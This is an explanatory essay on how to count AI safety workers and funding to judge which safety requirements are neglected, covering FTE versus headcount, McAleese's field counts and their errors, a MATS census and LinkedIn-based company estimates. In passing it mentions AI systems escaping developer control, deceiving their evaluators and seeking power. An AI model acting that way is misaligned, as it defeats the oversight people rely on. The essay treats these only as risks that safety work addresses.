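# Counting people and money to judge which AI safety requirements are neglected

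## What is counted and what the counts are meant to show

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. People in the field worry about AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended, small groups using AI to seize power, and attackers using it to build weapons. Some do technical work. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and they study the inner workings of neural networks to find out why they act as they do, which is called interpretability. Others work on company safety policies, laws, audits and agreements between governments.

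Names like "interpretability" are awkward to count against, because nobody can say when interpretability is finished or who has failed to supply it. It is easier to speak of requirements. A requirement is something that someone must do, or that must exist, for people to develop advanced AI safely, stated so that one can ask who is doing it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written by a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, contains a long list of safety work that translates readily into this form. Three examples:

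- Someone must guard the weights of powerful models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) against theft, and stop a dangerous system from getting out of its developer's control.
- Before releasing a system, its developer must have a safety case, that is, evidence that the system will not behave dangerously in the setting where people will use it.
- Laws must protect employees of AI companies who come forward about serious risks.

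For each of these requirements, one can ask who is working on it and expect an answer, even if the answer is nobody or a single overworked security team.

The question has practical uses. 80,000 Hours keeps a public ranking of problems, and its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* describes the entries as the issues where "additional people can have the greatest positive impact". A reader choosing a career wants to know where one more person would matter most, which may not be where the work matters most. A foundation officer faces the same question about grant money, and an official faces it when deciding which posts to create.

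### Why few workers count as a reason to join

The usual argument for counting comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. They commonly compare problems on three factors: importance (how much better the world would be if the problem were completely solved), tractability (how solvable it is) and neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to it). Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement's ideas, calls this an informal framework and names GiveWell and 80,000 Hours among the organisations that have used it.

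80,000 Hours also made a more formal version, which, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, multiplies the three factors to estimate the value of work on a problem. Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, work on a problem that nobody can make any progress on has no value, however large the problem is and however few people have tried. A medium-sized problem can also rank above a huge one if hardly anyone has worked on it.

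An extra worker should add more where workers are scarce, because of diminishing returns. People who start on a problem tend to take the easiest and most useful tasks first, which leaves less for those who come later. The first engineer protecting a company's model weights will probably start with the most exposed point of entry, while the twentieth may be guarding against an attack that few adversaries could carry out. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Feng describes a curve of impact against resources that climbs steeply and then flattens, so that each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. A low count therefore suggests that a problem is still on the steep part of the curve. Economists call the good done by one more person or dollar, given what is already there, its marginal value, and there is a formula for it. The essay *Against neglectedness* is one criticism of how much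 weight 80,000 Hours puts on neglectedness.

80,000 Hours applies the argument to AI as a whole. It estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and it cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100. Its current estimate, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, is "a few thousand" people working on the most important risks. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organisation, which has more than 8,000. It concludes from the gap that each extra person working on AI risks can make a bigger difference.

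The gap in numbers is real, and the entire field is about the size of one conservation charity. Whether that is too small depends on how much work the problem needs and how bad failure would be, and 80,000 Hours argues separately that it would be very bad. In a footnote, it grants that some other extremely serious problems, including factory farming, are even more neglected than AI risks in absolute terms, but it still ranks AI above them because of the potential scale of the harm. The difficulty of making progress can weigh against that ranking. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, in which 70% wanted more priority for safety research, while most judged alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

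Here, a requirement is "neglected" if it has few people or little money relative to its importance, so ten people may be plenty for one requirement and far too few for another.

A total for the field also doesn't show which requirements lack people, since a few thousand workers could all be in a handful of popular research topics, leaving others empty. 80,000 Hours does judge individual areas. When it updated its rankings, it added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to take and keep extraordinary power. It argued that, given how neglected the area is, working on it might be even more important than working on the risk of AI systems taking over. It also said the problem might turn out less pressing as more people looked into it. A judgment that an area is neglected can go out of date, partly because people act on it.

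### Neglected, underfunded, unowned

One of these words can easily apply where another doesn't, and the remedy differs in each case, but writers on priorities often use them interchangeably.

Suppose a law names an agency to receive reports from AI company employees who have seen something dangerous, but the agency has hired nobody to do this. The whistleblower protection requirement is then neglected even though responsibility for it is clear, and the remedy is to hire staff.

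Suppose that forty researchers in a dozen universities and companies write tests for whether an AI system deceives its evaluators, each as part of some other project. Nobody has taken on the job of keeping the collection complete, retiring tests that have leaked into training data, or telling developers which tests to run before a release. The requirement that a developer have a reliable and current set of such tests is therefore unowned, meaning that no person or organisation has taken responsibility for meeting it. Someone counting contributors would find forty and might well call the area healthy, but a forty-first who added another test would not fill this gap.

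"Underfunded" is narrower than "neglected". A requirement is underfunded when people are ready to do the work but lack the money for it. If a company advertises ten well-paid posts for specialists in protecting model weights and can fill only two, the requirement is neglected but not underfunded. More grant money would do little in the short run, though training people might help a good deal.

All three cases are invented, but they show a limit of any tally. Counting people and dollars can provide evidence that a requirement is neglected, and sometimes that it is underfunded. To learn whether it has an owner, one has to look for a person or organisation that has accepted the job and confirm this with them.

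### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Statisticians were working out how to count the people doing research long before anyone did so for AI safety. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets the international rules for measuring research and development in its *Frascati Manual*. The manual distinguishes two measures of staff. A headcount is the number of people who do any of the work, regardless of how much time they spend on it. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE.

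If ten university researchers each spend 30% of their working time on a requirement, the headcount is ten and the full-time-equivalent (FTE) figure is three (10 × 0.3). The FTE figure is more useful for estimating how much work gets done in a year, while the headcount is more useful for estimating how many people understand the subject well enough to take on more of it.

Counting people by headcount instead of full-time equivalents (FTE) can change which requirement looks more neglected. Suppose ten people work on one requirement, for a total of three FTE, and four people work full time on another. A funder looking for the more neglected requirement would choose the second by headcount and the first by FTE.

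A third possible answer for the ten researchers is zero, because a count limited to the staff of organisations devoted to the subject would leave out university teachers who give it part of their week. The OECD recommends FTEs because counting only people employed in research establishments underestimates the effort, and counting everyone who spends some time on research overestimates it. It uses headcounts for other purposes, such as recording researchers' ages or national origins and linking research staff to figures on education and employment.

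Counting FTEs requires somebody to know or guess each person's share of time. Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, publishes research staff numbers as both headcounts and FTEs. Its figures come from surveys run by national authorities, and the main figures are legally required. People who count AI safety workers have no such legal backing, and when they report FTEs, they often estimate the time shares themselves. FTEs also treat ten people at 30% as equal to three people at full time, which is doubtful if each of the ten has to spend part of that 30% keeping up with the field.

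### The scope rule

Counting first requires a scope rule, which is a rule for deciding which work, people or grants belong to AI safety.

Even in official research statistics, where the rules are decades old, it is hard to decide whom and what to count. Eurostat counts managers, administrators, technicians and clerical staff who serve research directly. It excludes canteen and security staff but includes their wages in research spending. A cost per researcher calculated from these figures therefore includes wages for people who are not in the staff count. Some cases have no principled answer. The OECD calls it a moot point whether the bookkeeping for a research project is part of the research, and by convention counts it if someone does it in close proximity to the research.

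For AI safety, the harder cases concern the content of the work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to shape its behaviour. 80,000 Hours lists it among the technical approaches to safety and notes that developers currently use it on most of the leading models. An engineer who uses it to make a chatbot more pleasant to customers counts as an AI safety worker if the scope rule goes by method, but not if it goes by purpose. The OECD faced the same choice when it classified government research budgets, and generally preferred to sort programmes by purpose, which it considered more fundamental for policy. But purpose is harder to observe from outside, a serious drawback for someone working from websites and staff lists.

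Much of the difference between 1,100 people and "a few thousand" is probably due to scope. 80,000 Hours thinks the lower figure may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It gives no breakdown of its own higher figure, and it cautions that not all of those people focus on AI systems that seek power. Neither figure is therefore a count of the people working on that risk alone.

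### The order of the work

Counting to find neglected requirements involves six steps, and the order matters, since a mistake early on passes into everything after it.

1. Fix the scope. The counter writes down the requirements and the scope rule before looking up a single organisation. Otherwise it is tempting to bend the rule whenever a familiar group falls outside it.

2. Count the people, in headcount and in FTE where possible, and record the date.

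3. Count the money from philanthropists, governments and companies. The main trap is double counting, as when the same dollar appears once at the foundation that gave it and again at the institute that spent it. People and money also overlap, because most of a research grant may go on the salaries of people already in the headcount. They are two views of one effort, and adding them together makes no sense.

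4. Divide the people and the money among the requirements. This needs an allocation rule, which decides how to share out an organisation that works on several things. If a group of twelve works on both interpretability and evaluations, the counter may assign six to each, or ask the group how it spends its time. Writing twelve under both headings turns twelve people into twenty-four.

5. Test the error. In the example above, the ten part-time researchers made three FTE against a rival requirement's four. If they in fact spend 45% of their time on the work, they make four and a half, and the ranking flips. A counter who only guessed at the 30% has no business calling either requirement the more neglected.

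6. Reach a verdict. This means setting the tested figures against the importance of each requirement and how much work it needs, and asking separately whether it has an owner. The OECD cautions that it can be dangerous to use research statistics "neat" and advises reading them alongside whatever qualitative information bears on the case. For a requirement in AI safety that might be something as simple as a conversation with the three people who are supposed to be working on it.

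## Counting people at AI safety organisations

80,000 Hours' figure of 1,100 people comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated the staff at each in FTE, and added up the estimates. He arrived at about 600 FTE for technical work and about 500 for non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy.

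This was his second estimate. His first, in 2022, was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE. The earlier figures he collected at that time were rough, from about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020 to between 100 and 200 in 2022. His 300 is easy to confuse with 80,000 Hours' 300 for the same year, which had a range of 100 to 1,500 and included people in policy or governance.

### How McAleese built the list

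McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also shared data with him. When a reader asked whether the staff numbers came from the AI tool, McAleese replied that he had used it only to find organisations and had then visited their websites himself.

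For each organisation he looked at the team page, at LinkedIn, and at what the organisation had produced and who had worked on it. The number he wrote down was then "an intuitive guess". At large companies he worked from research agendas and publications, and tried to include only teams that spend all their time on technical safety or interpretability. This gave 30 FTE at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that used a much wider definition, identified 119 safety staff at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

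Many of the numbers look like guesses. Of the 114 entries in the two lists, 62 are multiples of five, whereas exact counts would produce about 23. In 2022 McAleese gave each organisation a low, a middle and a high figure, with a note on his confidence. For example, he put the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge at 2, 3 and 7. The 2025 lists give only one number for each organisation, so a reader can't be sure which are counts and which are guesses. METR's 31 looks like a count of names on a page, while the European AI Office's 50 looks like a guess.

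The scope rule also changed between the two counts. In 2022 McAleese counted only researchers working to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent catastrophe on that scale. The 2025 post has no written rule, but when readers asked for one, he said he had included organisations that focused on AGI safety or contributed significantly to it, through research or non-technical work like governance and advocacy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Under this wider rule, the count includes the campaigners at Pause AI, with 20 FTE, and the officials at the European AI Office.

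For non-technical work, the change of rule makes the two counts hard to compare. Some of the rise from 100 to 500 in three years is real, since 195 of the 489 FTE in the non-technical list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including government bodies in London, Brussels and Washington. The other 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese found only 100 people. Some of those organisations have certainly grown, but others probably have more people in the 2025 list because he counted them more generously.

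### Two totals for one count

Copies of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give different totals for the technical list. One copy of the Effective Altruism Forum version gives 620 active FTE, while another copy of that version and the LessWrong copy give 604. So the two figures are almost certainly the same count before and after a correction.

A reader prompted the correction by noticing that Apart Research, a group that runs research events and programmes, appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. The reader wondered whether the rows separated core staff from volunteers, but McAleese said the duplication was a mistake. The corrected list has one row for Apart Research, with 30 FTE.

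The old rows add up to 649, but the printed total was 645. Correcting 50 to 30 lowers the sum to 629, which is 20 below the old sum but only 16 below the printed total. Subtracting 25 FTE at three groups that had closed by the end of 2024 leaves 604. The total printed under the corrected table is still 645, so anyone who copies it will repeat the error.

The non-technical figures have a smaller mismatch. McAleese's corrected text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, but the table has 45 rows that add up to 489 FTE. He may have added four organisations to his spreadsheet after readers wrote in, without updating the printed table. These mismatches matter little for a total of "about 1,100". They matter more to someone sorting the organisations by requirement, who should start from the 69 technical and 45 non-technical rows rather than the headline figures.

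### The growth rate

McAleese also estimated that technical FTE had grown by 21% a year, by fitting a curve to yearly totals for 2010 to 2025. He had only each organisation's present size and founding year, so he needed a rule to estimate its size in the years between.

His 2025 rule assumed that an organisation had as many people in every year since its founding as it has today. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 FTE in the list, so the model counts 30 people doing technical safety work there in 2010. That is 60% of the model's total for the field in that year.

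In 2022 he had used a linear ramp. As he later described it, an organisation starts with one person and grows by equal steps to its present size. In a formula, an organisation founded in year f that has N people in 2025 had this many in year t:

1 + (N − 1) × (t − f) / (2025 − f)

For Google DeepMind this gives 1 person in 2010, about 11 in 2015 and about 20 in 2020. The table applies both rules to the 69 rows of the corrected technical list and includes the closed groups up to 2024.

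| Year | DeepMind, constant size | DeepMind, linear ramp | Whole list, constant size | Whole list, linear ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 1 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 30 | 11 | 56 | 25 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 30 | 24 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 604 | 604 |

Both columns for the whole list end at 604 because the two rules differ only in their estimates for earlier years. The constant-size rule puts more people in the early years, so its totals grow more slowly. An exponential curve fitted to its totals for 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year, the rate McAleese published. The same fit to the ramp totals gives about 30%.

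A reader who remembered the field in 2015 told McAleese that his estimate of around 50 people for that year was too high, and guessed that at most 30 were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and blamed the constant rule, citing DeepMind as an example. The ramp gives an estimate of 25, which fits the reader's guess well.

The choice of rule has already affected a judgment about neglect. Another reader compared the 21% with growth in research that makes AI more capable, which they put at 30% to 40% a year, partly from staff growth at companies like OpenAI. They concluded that safety was growing a bit more slowly. If safety is growing at 30% instead, the gap mostly disappears. Similarly, anyone who compares the 28% a year that McAleese reported in 2022 with the 21% he reported in 2025 might think the field had slowed down, but most of the difference comes from the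 switch between rules.

The constant rule also means that the total can only rise when a new organisation opens, because no organisation ever changes size. In 2025 five new groups added 24 FTE and three closures removed 25, so the modelled field shrank by one FTE. It would have shrunk by the same amount even if every existing organisation had doubled its staff. When a reader suggested that the flattening curve might mean growth was levelling off, McAleese answered that it was only September, so the dataset was still missing groups that would be founded later in the year. This is true, but the total would leave out hiring at established groups in any month.

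The ramp isn't right either. McAleese pointed out that it fails for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. He also counted 2022 directly and found 300 technical FTE, about 80 of them outside his listed organisations, which allows a partial check. The constant rule gives 386 for 2022 and the ramp gives 158, so the true number is probably between them. It would be better to find old team pages for the dozen largest organisations in a web archive and use the actual headcounts.

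Comparing the two direct counts avoids relying on either rule. The count rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from better searching. The 2025 list has 39 technical groups founded by 2022, whereas the 2022 count included only 20.

People used the old figure long after 2022. In March 2024 Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what had happened to the figure of 400 people in AI safety, which Vaipan dated to 2020. McAleese answered with his 2022 estimate and suggested projecting it forward at 28% a year, which gives about 580 after a year and a half (400 × 1.28^1.5). He had estimated the 28% for technical researchers only, but here he applied it to everybody. He also suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organisations, so the real number could be much higher.

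### Checking single entries

The people in an organisation-based count are best placed to check it, and several of them replied to the post. The table lists their corrections beside those from two later sources.

| Entry | McAleese's FTE | Correction | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 10 and 40 | 30, in one row | A reader, accepted by McAleese |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 | About 18 | A researcher there |
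| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | About 6 | A member of staff, who thought a quarter might fit |
| Google DeepMind, technical | 30 | More than 40 | A reader |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 10 | No staff of its own | A contractor who surveyed the field in 2026 |
| METR | 31 | 35 in August 2026 | Business Insider |

A later report supports McAleese's count for METR, which tests what the newest AI models can do. METR had a team of 35 when Business Insider visited its office about a year after the count, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on Business Insider's article. A few hires in that year would explain the difference, and the 35 may include people who do no research.

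The Leverhulme Centre's entry of 25 people appears less reliable. The centre studies AI across ethics and the humanities as well as governance. A member of its staff estimated that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the governance of highly advanced AI, and expected similar overcounts at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on safety and could lower this one. In 2022 a reader had told him that very few researchers at the centre focused on AI safety, and after some discussion he settled on four. Three years later the entry was 25. Nobody seems to have carried the correction over, which is a reason to keep a note beside each number explaining where it came from.

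Apart Research's figure is already fixed, and METR's differs only because time passed. The remaining four corrections change individual entries a lot (10 becomes 18, 25 becomes 6, 30 becomes 40 and 10 becomes 0), but the combined total only falls from 75 to 64, because the overcounts and undercounts largely cancel. Errors probably cancel in the same way across the whole list. However, readers mostly write in about entries that are wrong, so these four corrections are weak evidence of how accurate a typical row is.

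Someone counting people for a single requirement can't rely on errors to cancel out. If only two or three organisations work on the requirement, one headcount that is wrong by half can determine whether it looks neglected. Whoever is counting should write to the organisations and ask how many people work on it.

Errors from missing organisations don't cancel out either, because each omission can only lower the total. Readers named several missing policy groups, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. Another is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that had 34 employees in spring 2026. That would make it the third largest entry in the non-technical list, behind the European AI Office and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

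The largest gap in the count may be China. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told McAleese that many Chinese technical groups were missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has only one row for a Chinese institution, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTE. The search method partly explains this. In Britain and the United States, much AI safety work happens at small nonprofits whose websites state their purpose. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, partly because charity rules make them hard to fund, and that the government has to lead. People there who want to work on AI risk can choose between an underfunded PhD and a handful of jobs. Chinese AI safety work is therefore mostly in universities, state institutes and companies, so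 a search for organisations devoted to AI safety will tend to miss it.

### People outside the listed organisations

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also raised the undercount that 80,000 Hours mentions. McAleese had presented his total as the size of the field, but it counted only people working at AI safety organisations. The researcher knew from their own work in academia that a lot of technical safety research happens outside these organisations, and expected the same in other sectors. The total also included some employees of safety organisations who don't work on safety, but the researcher expected this overcount to be smaller than the undercount.

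McAleese agreed entirely. He said he was using the staff of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that his method would miss, for example, a researcher who thinks of themselves as working on language models and divides the week between ordinary benchmark testing and new alignment methods. The objector answered that it also misses people who work on safety more or less full time but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. Estimating time shares, as the OECD does for university researchers, could account for the first group, but the second can be counted only by looking at what people publish or by asking them.

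McAleese said he might add an "other" category, like the one in his 2022 count. He estimated that category at about 80 technical people, including independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes, and about 10 non-technical people. He based this on about eight researchers he had found on Google Scholar who weren't at any listed organisation. In 2025 he replaced the category with rows for particular university groups and two individuals, so academics not covered by those rows were no longer counted.

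His Google Scholar search suggests that the non-technical list may leave out many people. In 2022 he found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their profiles, and in 2025 he found over 300. Researchers choose their own tags, and many of them may work on privacy or discrimination and have little interest in catastrophic risk. But his non-technical list for 2025 has only about 500 FTE, including campaigners, officials and grant-makers. If even a third of the tagged researchers work at places he didn't list, that total substantially undercounts researchers.

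Counting people at AI safety organisations misses a larger share of the people working on some requirements than on others. Few people outside these organisations are likely to be tracking whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so the count should include most of those who do. But robustness, which means making models resistant to manipulated inputs, is a standard topic in university machine learning, so the count will miss most of the people working on it. Using the same list of organisations for both requirements will therefore make robustness look more neglected than it is, while the estimate for tracking promises may be about right.

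### The MATS census

In spring 2026 MATS Research paid an independent contractor to try to find every organisation working on AI safety, whether through research, policy, training or anything else, and to establish or estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. The work took several weeks, and almost all the information was public. MATS owns the data, and the contractor expected it to publish a formal report later in 2026. The contractor's own notes, which MATS did not endorse, leave out the totals but describe the decisions involved in counting.

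McAleese estimated only the number of people. A census that records both people and spending for each organisation lets a reader check one against the other. An organisation with nine staff that spends $200,000 a year probably has some volunteers or part-time workers. One with two staff that spends $5 million may be passing money on to others.

Some people were listed at more than one organisation. The contractor kept seeing the same name in senior positions and found one man listed at four companies. Ryan Kidd explained that he had funded many safety organisations for a long time, and that funders often take leadership or advisory roles at the groups they support. Each of the four websites may be accurate, but adding up their team pages would count him four times, and he may spend only a few hours a month at each company.

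McAleese had the same problem in 2022. His first version had a separate row for people who post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. A reader looked at eight authors of the year's top posts and found that four or five already worked at organisations elsewhere in his table. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and made a new estimate for people outside the listed organisations.

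The reliable way to avoid this is to list people by name and count each as at most one FTE, however many posts they hold. This takes much longer than copying numbers from team pages. A quicker version covers only directors, advisers and mentors on training programmes, who are most likely to have a second job.

Five organisations have current staff in both McAleese's technical and non-technical lists. Epoch AI has 5 technical and 20 non-technical FTE, the UK's AI Security Institute has 50 and 25, the Center for AI Safety has 5 and 5, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rows in each. He may have counted some people twice if he estimated each figure separately instead of dividing each organisation's staff between the lists, but he doesn't explain which he did.

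Contractors, by contrast, are undercounted. The contractor who compiled the census pointed out that they aren't counted in it, although they had spent weeks on paid work for an AI safety organisation. Someone who does contract research for three groups can be missing from all three team pages. A count of money would include this work, since the fees appear in somebody's spending.

The contractor also found many abandoned websites that had a statement of the problem, a call to action and a contact address. Counting each group as one FTE would overstate the number of people working, but leaving them all out could miss active groups. After the contractor used one site as an example in the notes, someone told them that the group behind it might still be working quietly. Another group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, looked similar at first, but it published regularly, had nine staff, and had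 launched an advertising campaign worth at least $100,000 in 2025.

Abandoned websites are most misleading when the question is whether anyone is responsible for a requirement. They often focus on one narrow problem and may contain the clearest claim of responsibility anyone has made for it. A researcher who takes that claim at face value will mark the requirement as covered. Avoiding this mistake requires recent evidence of activity, such as a publication or a reply to an email.

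For other organisations, AI safety is only part of their work. Non-Trivial runs an online programme for young researchers on several global problems, including climate change, global health and AI. The contractor estimated that between 10% and 25% of Non-Trivial's money and effort went to people working on AI risk, but found it odd to count a fraction of a scholarship programme as part of the field. The contractor expected such cases to become far more common as AI safety becomes a mainstream concern.

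The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is harder still to count. It helps the foundation Coefficient Giving to administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 groups, and pays living stipends to some researchers. Many of the projects it supports have nothing to do with AI, and most of the researchers it helps belong to a university or institute that will already be in the count. McAleese included it in his 2022 list with five non-technical researchers, then deleted it after a reader told him that it had no full-time research staff. But its administrators do useful work for AI safety, and a counter who follows Eurostat and includes staff who directly support research would have to include some of them.

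The China AI Safety and Development Association is the clearest example of an organisation that isn't a workplace. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents China abroad on AI risk and advises the government at home. The contractor reported that it has no staff and almost no budget, whereas McAleese had given it 10 FTE. The people who act for it are employees of its member institutions, so anyone who lists both the association and any of its members will count the same people twice. Yet the association matters a great deal for the requirement that China have a body able to discuss AI risks with other governments, so a headcount of zero would be a misleading reason to call that requirement neglected.

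The scope rule was difficult from the start. The contractor had thought of AI safety mainly as preventing human extinction or disempowerment, but then came across groups that collect accounts of mental health crises linked to chatbots, and a four-member group that brings Buddhist contemplative ideas to AI ethics. The search also turned up serious work that the contractor hadn't considered part of the field. FlexHEG, for example, designs mechanisms for AI chips that would let owners prove how they are using the chips without revealing private information. Regulators who wanted to limit large training runs would need something like this.

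As that last case shows, a counter who lists the requirements before looking up any organisation will leave out any they haven't thought of. One compromise is to write the list first, search, add any requirements the search turns up, and then go through all the organisations again with the longer list.

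## Counting safety staff inside AI companies and universities

A list of safety organisations misses much of the safety work at AI companies and universities. The companies don't publish how many people they employ on safety, and few university researchers call their work AI safety. People have therefore relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles for the companies and published papers for the universities.

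### Glass.ai's count of company staff

For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI companies how many people they employ on safety. They declined to tell her, so she asked Glass.ai to work it out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material online. The firm identified 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mint, which reprinted the column, the four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

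Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly. It counted people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. It also included fellows on temporary contracts, people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

These choices make the 373 hard to interpret. Olson describes all of them as working full time on safety, but bug bounty participants are usually outsiders working in their spare time, and they wouldn't be among the 11,000 employees. A "member of technical staff" could be doing almost anything, so Glass.ai must have relied on other profile details, which the column doesn't explain. The count probably misses people who work on safety but whose LinkedIn pages say little about their jobs. Olson acknowledges that the analysis likely misses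 some staff and is only a rough approximation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that her estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't reply. Olson concluded that safety might not be the priority the companies claim, since she had to rely on LinkedIn. Her reliance on LinkedIn is weak evidence for this, because by her own account the companies are secretive about most of their work. The companies' objections are also weak evidence, because a higher number would make them look better and none of them provided one.

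### Why Anthropic has 119 people in one count and 40 in another

Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic was 119, about three times McAleese's 40. Differences in scope could explain most of the gap. McAleese counted only full-time technical teams, which leaves out security engineers, staff who protect vulnerable users, and probably most fellows. His list of non-technical organisations also omits Anthropic, so his total excludes its policy staff. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out other leading companies with safety and governance teams.

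Timing also matters because Glass.ai counted about six months later, and Anthropic was growing quickly. If Anthropic's research teams had grown by half in that time, McAleese's 40 would have become 60, leaving 59 people to attribute to differences in scope. Including a security department and one intake of fellows could account for those 59. McAleese also said he might have underestimated the numbers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

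The gap is wider at the other companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 technical FTE at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 45 in total. Glass.ai found 254 people at those two companies and xAI combined (373 − 119), and Olson doesn't break this figure down by company. The 45 technical FTE are less than a fifth of the 254.

Neither figure for Anthropic measures how many people guard its model weights. McAleese's count of 40 excludes them by design, while Glass.ai's 119 combines them with alignment researchers and people who work on chatbot users' mental health.

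### Anthropic's claim that safety runs through every team

Anthropic replied to Olson that safety was embedded across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". Anthropic could easily settle the second claim by counting these people and publishing the number.

The claim about embedded work is harder to test because it concerns shares of people's time. If 1,000 engineers outside the safety teams each spent 5% of their time on safety, they would add 50 FTE, but Glass.ai would probably have found none of them. So Anthropic could be right even if Glass.ai had counted the dedicated staff perfectly.

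If the claim is true, adverts for product and infrastructure jobs should list safety tasks among the duties. Safety papers, and the reports that companies publish with new models, should have authors from teams without "safety" in their names. Former employees of ordinary product teams should be able to describe the safety work they did. An outsider can check all of these to some extent.

Job adverts are the easiest source to check. Epoch AI read the open roles at the leading companies for signs of their priorities and found, for example, five Anthropic roles aimed at improving its coding tool and ten similar ones at OpenAI. The same method could be used to look for safety duties. However, Epoch AI learned almost nothing about sales from Google DeepMind's adverts, because Google's sales organisation handles distribution. Google employees may also do some of the work of protecting DeepMind's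 models, and a count based on DeepMind's adverts would miss them.

Job adverts also differ from the work people do. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that adverts may reflect personnel department templates or wishful requirements, and that employers never intend to fill some of the advertised jobs. A paragraph about caring for safety that appears in every Anthropic advert would be weak evidence of safety work compared with an advert for a database engineer that asks for someone to log and review dangerous requests.

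Published research is a less reliable guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Finke, used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index were about safety. The safety share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched. They also noted that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the count leaves out most of the work that safety should be compared with. Finke suggested that Anthropic's share might have fallen simply because its product teams became more vocal.

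The number of papers these companies publish can't be used to estimate their staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025, Anthropic with 62, and Google and DeepMind together with 969, all adjusted for authorship. Judged by these counts, OpenAI's entire research effort would be a fifteenth the size of Google's.

Insiders are sometimes the best source. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on AGI safety had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). A former employee has a point of view but knows who was on the team. LinkedIn would show the same departures only after people had updated their profiles.

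A headcount also leaves out computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, then dissolved the team within a year. That much computing power could let a small team do far more work, and losing it could severely limit the team without changing the number of people. Olson also notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, the moral guidelines for its model Claude. She sees this as a sign of low investment, but a single author may be enough for a requirement like that.

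Someone who can't get staff figures from Anthropic should record the safety work embedded there as unknown, not zero. It would help to ask about one requirement at a time, such as "How many people spend most of their week protecting model weights?", because the company may find that easier to answer than a question about safety in general.

### Counting academic work by papers

For universities, analysts usually count papers instead of listing staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET, has made the largest such effort. It combines several databases into a collection of more than 280 million articles and uses software to label the ones about AI safety.

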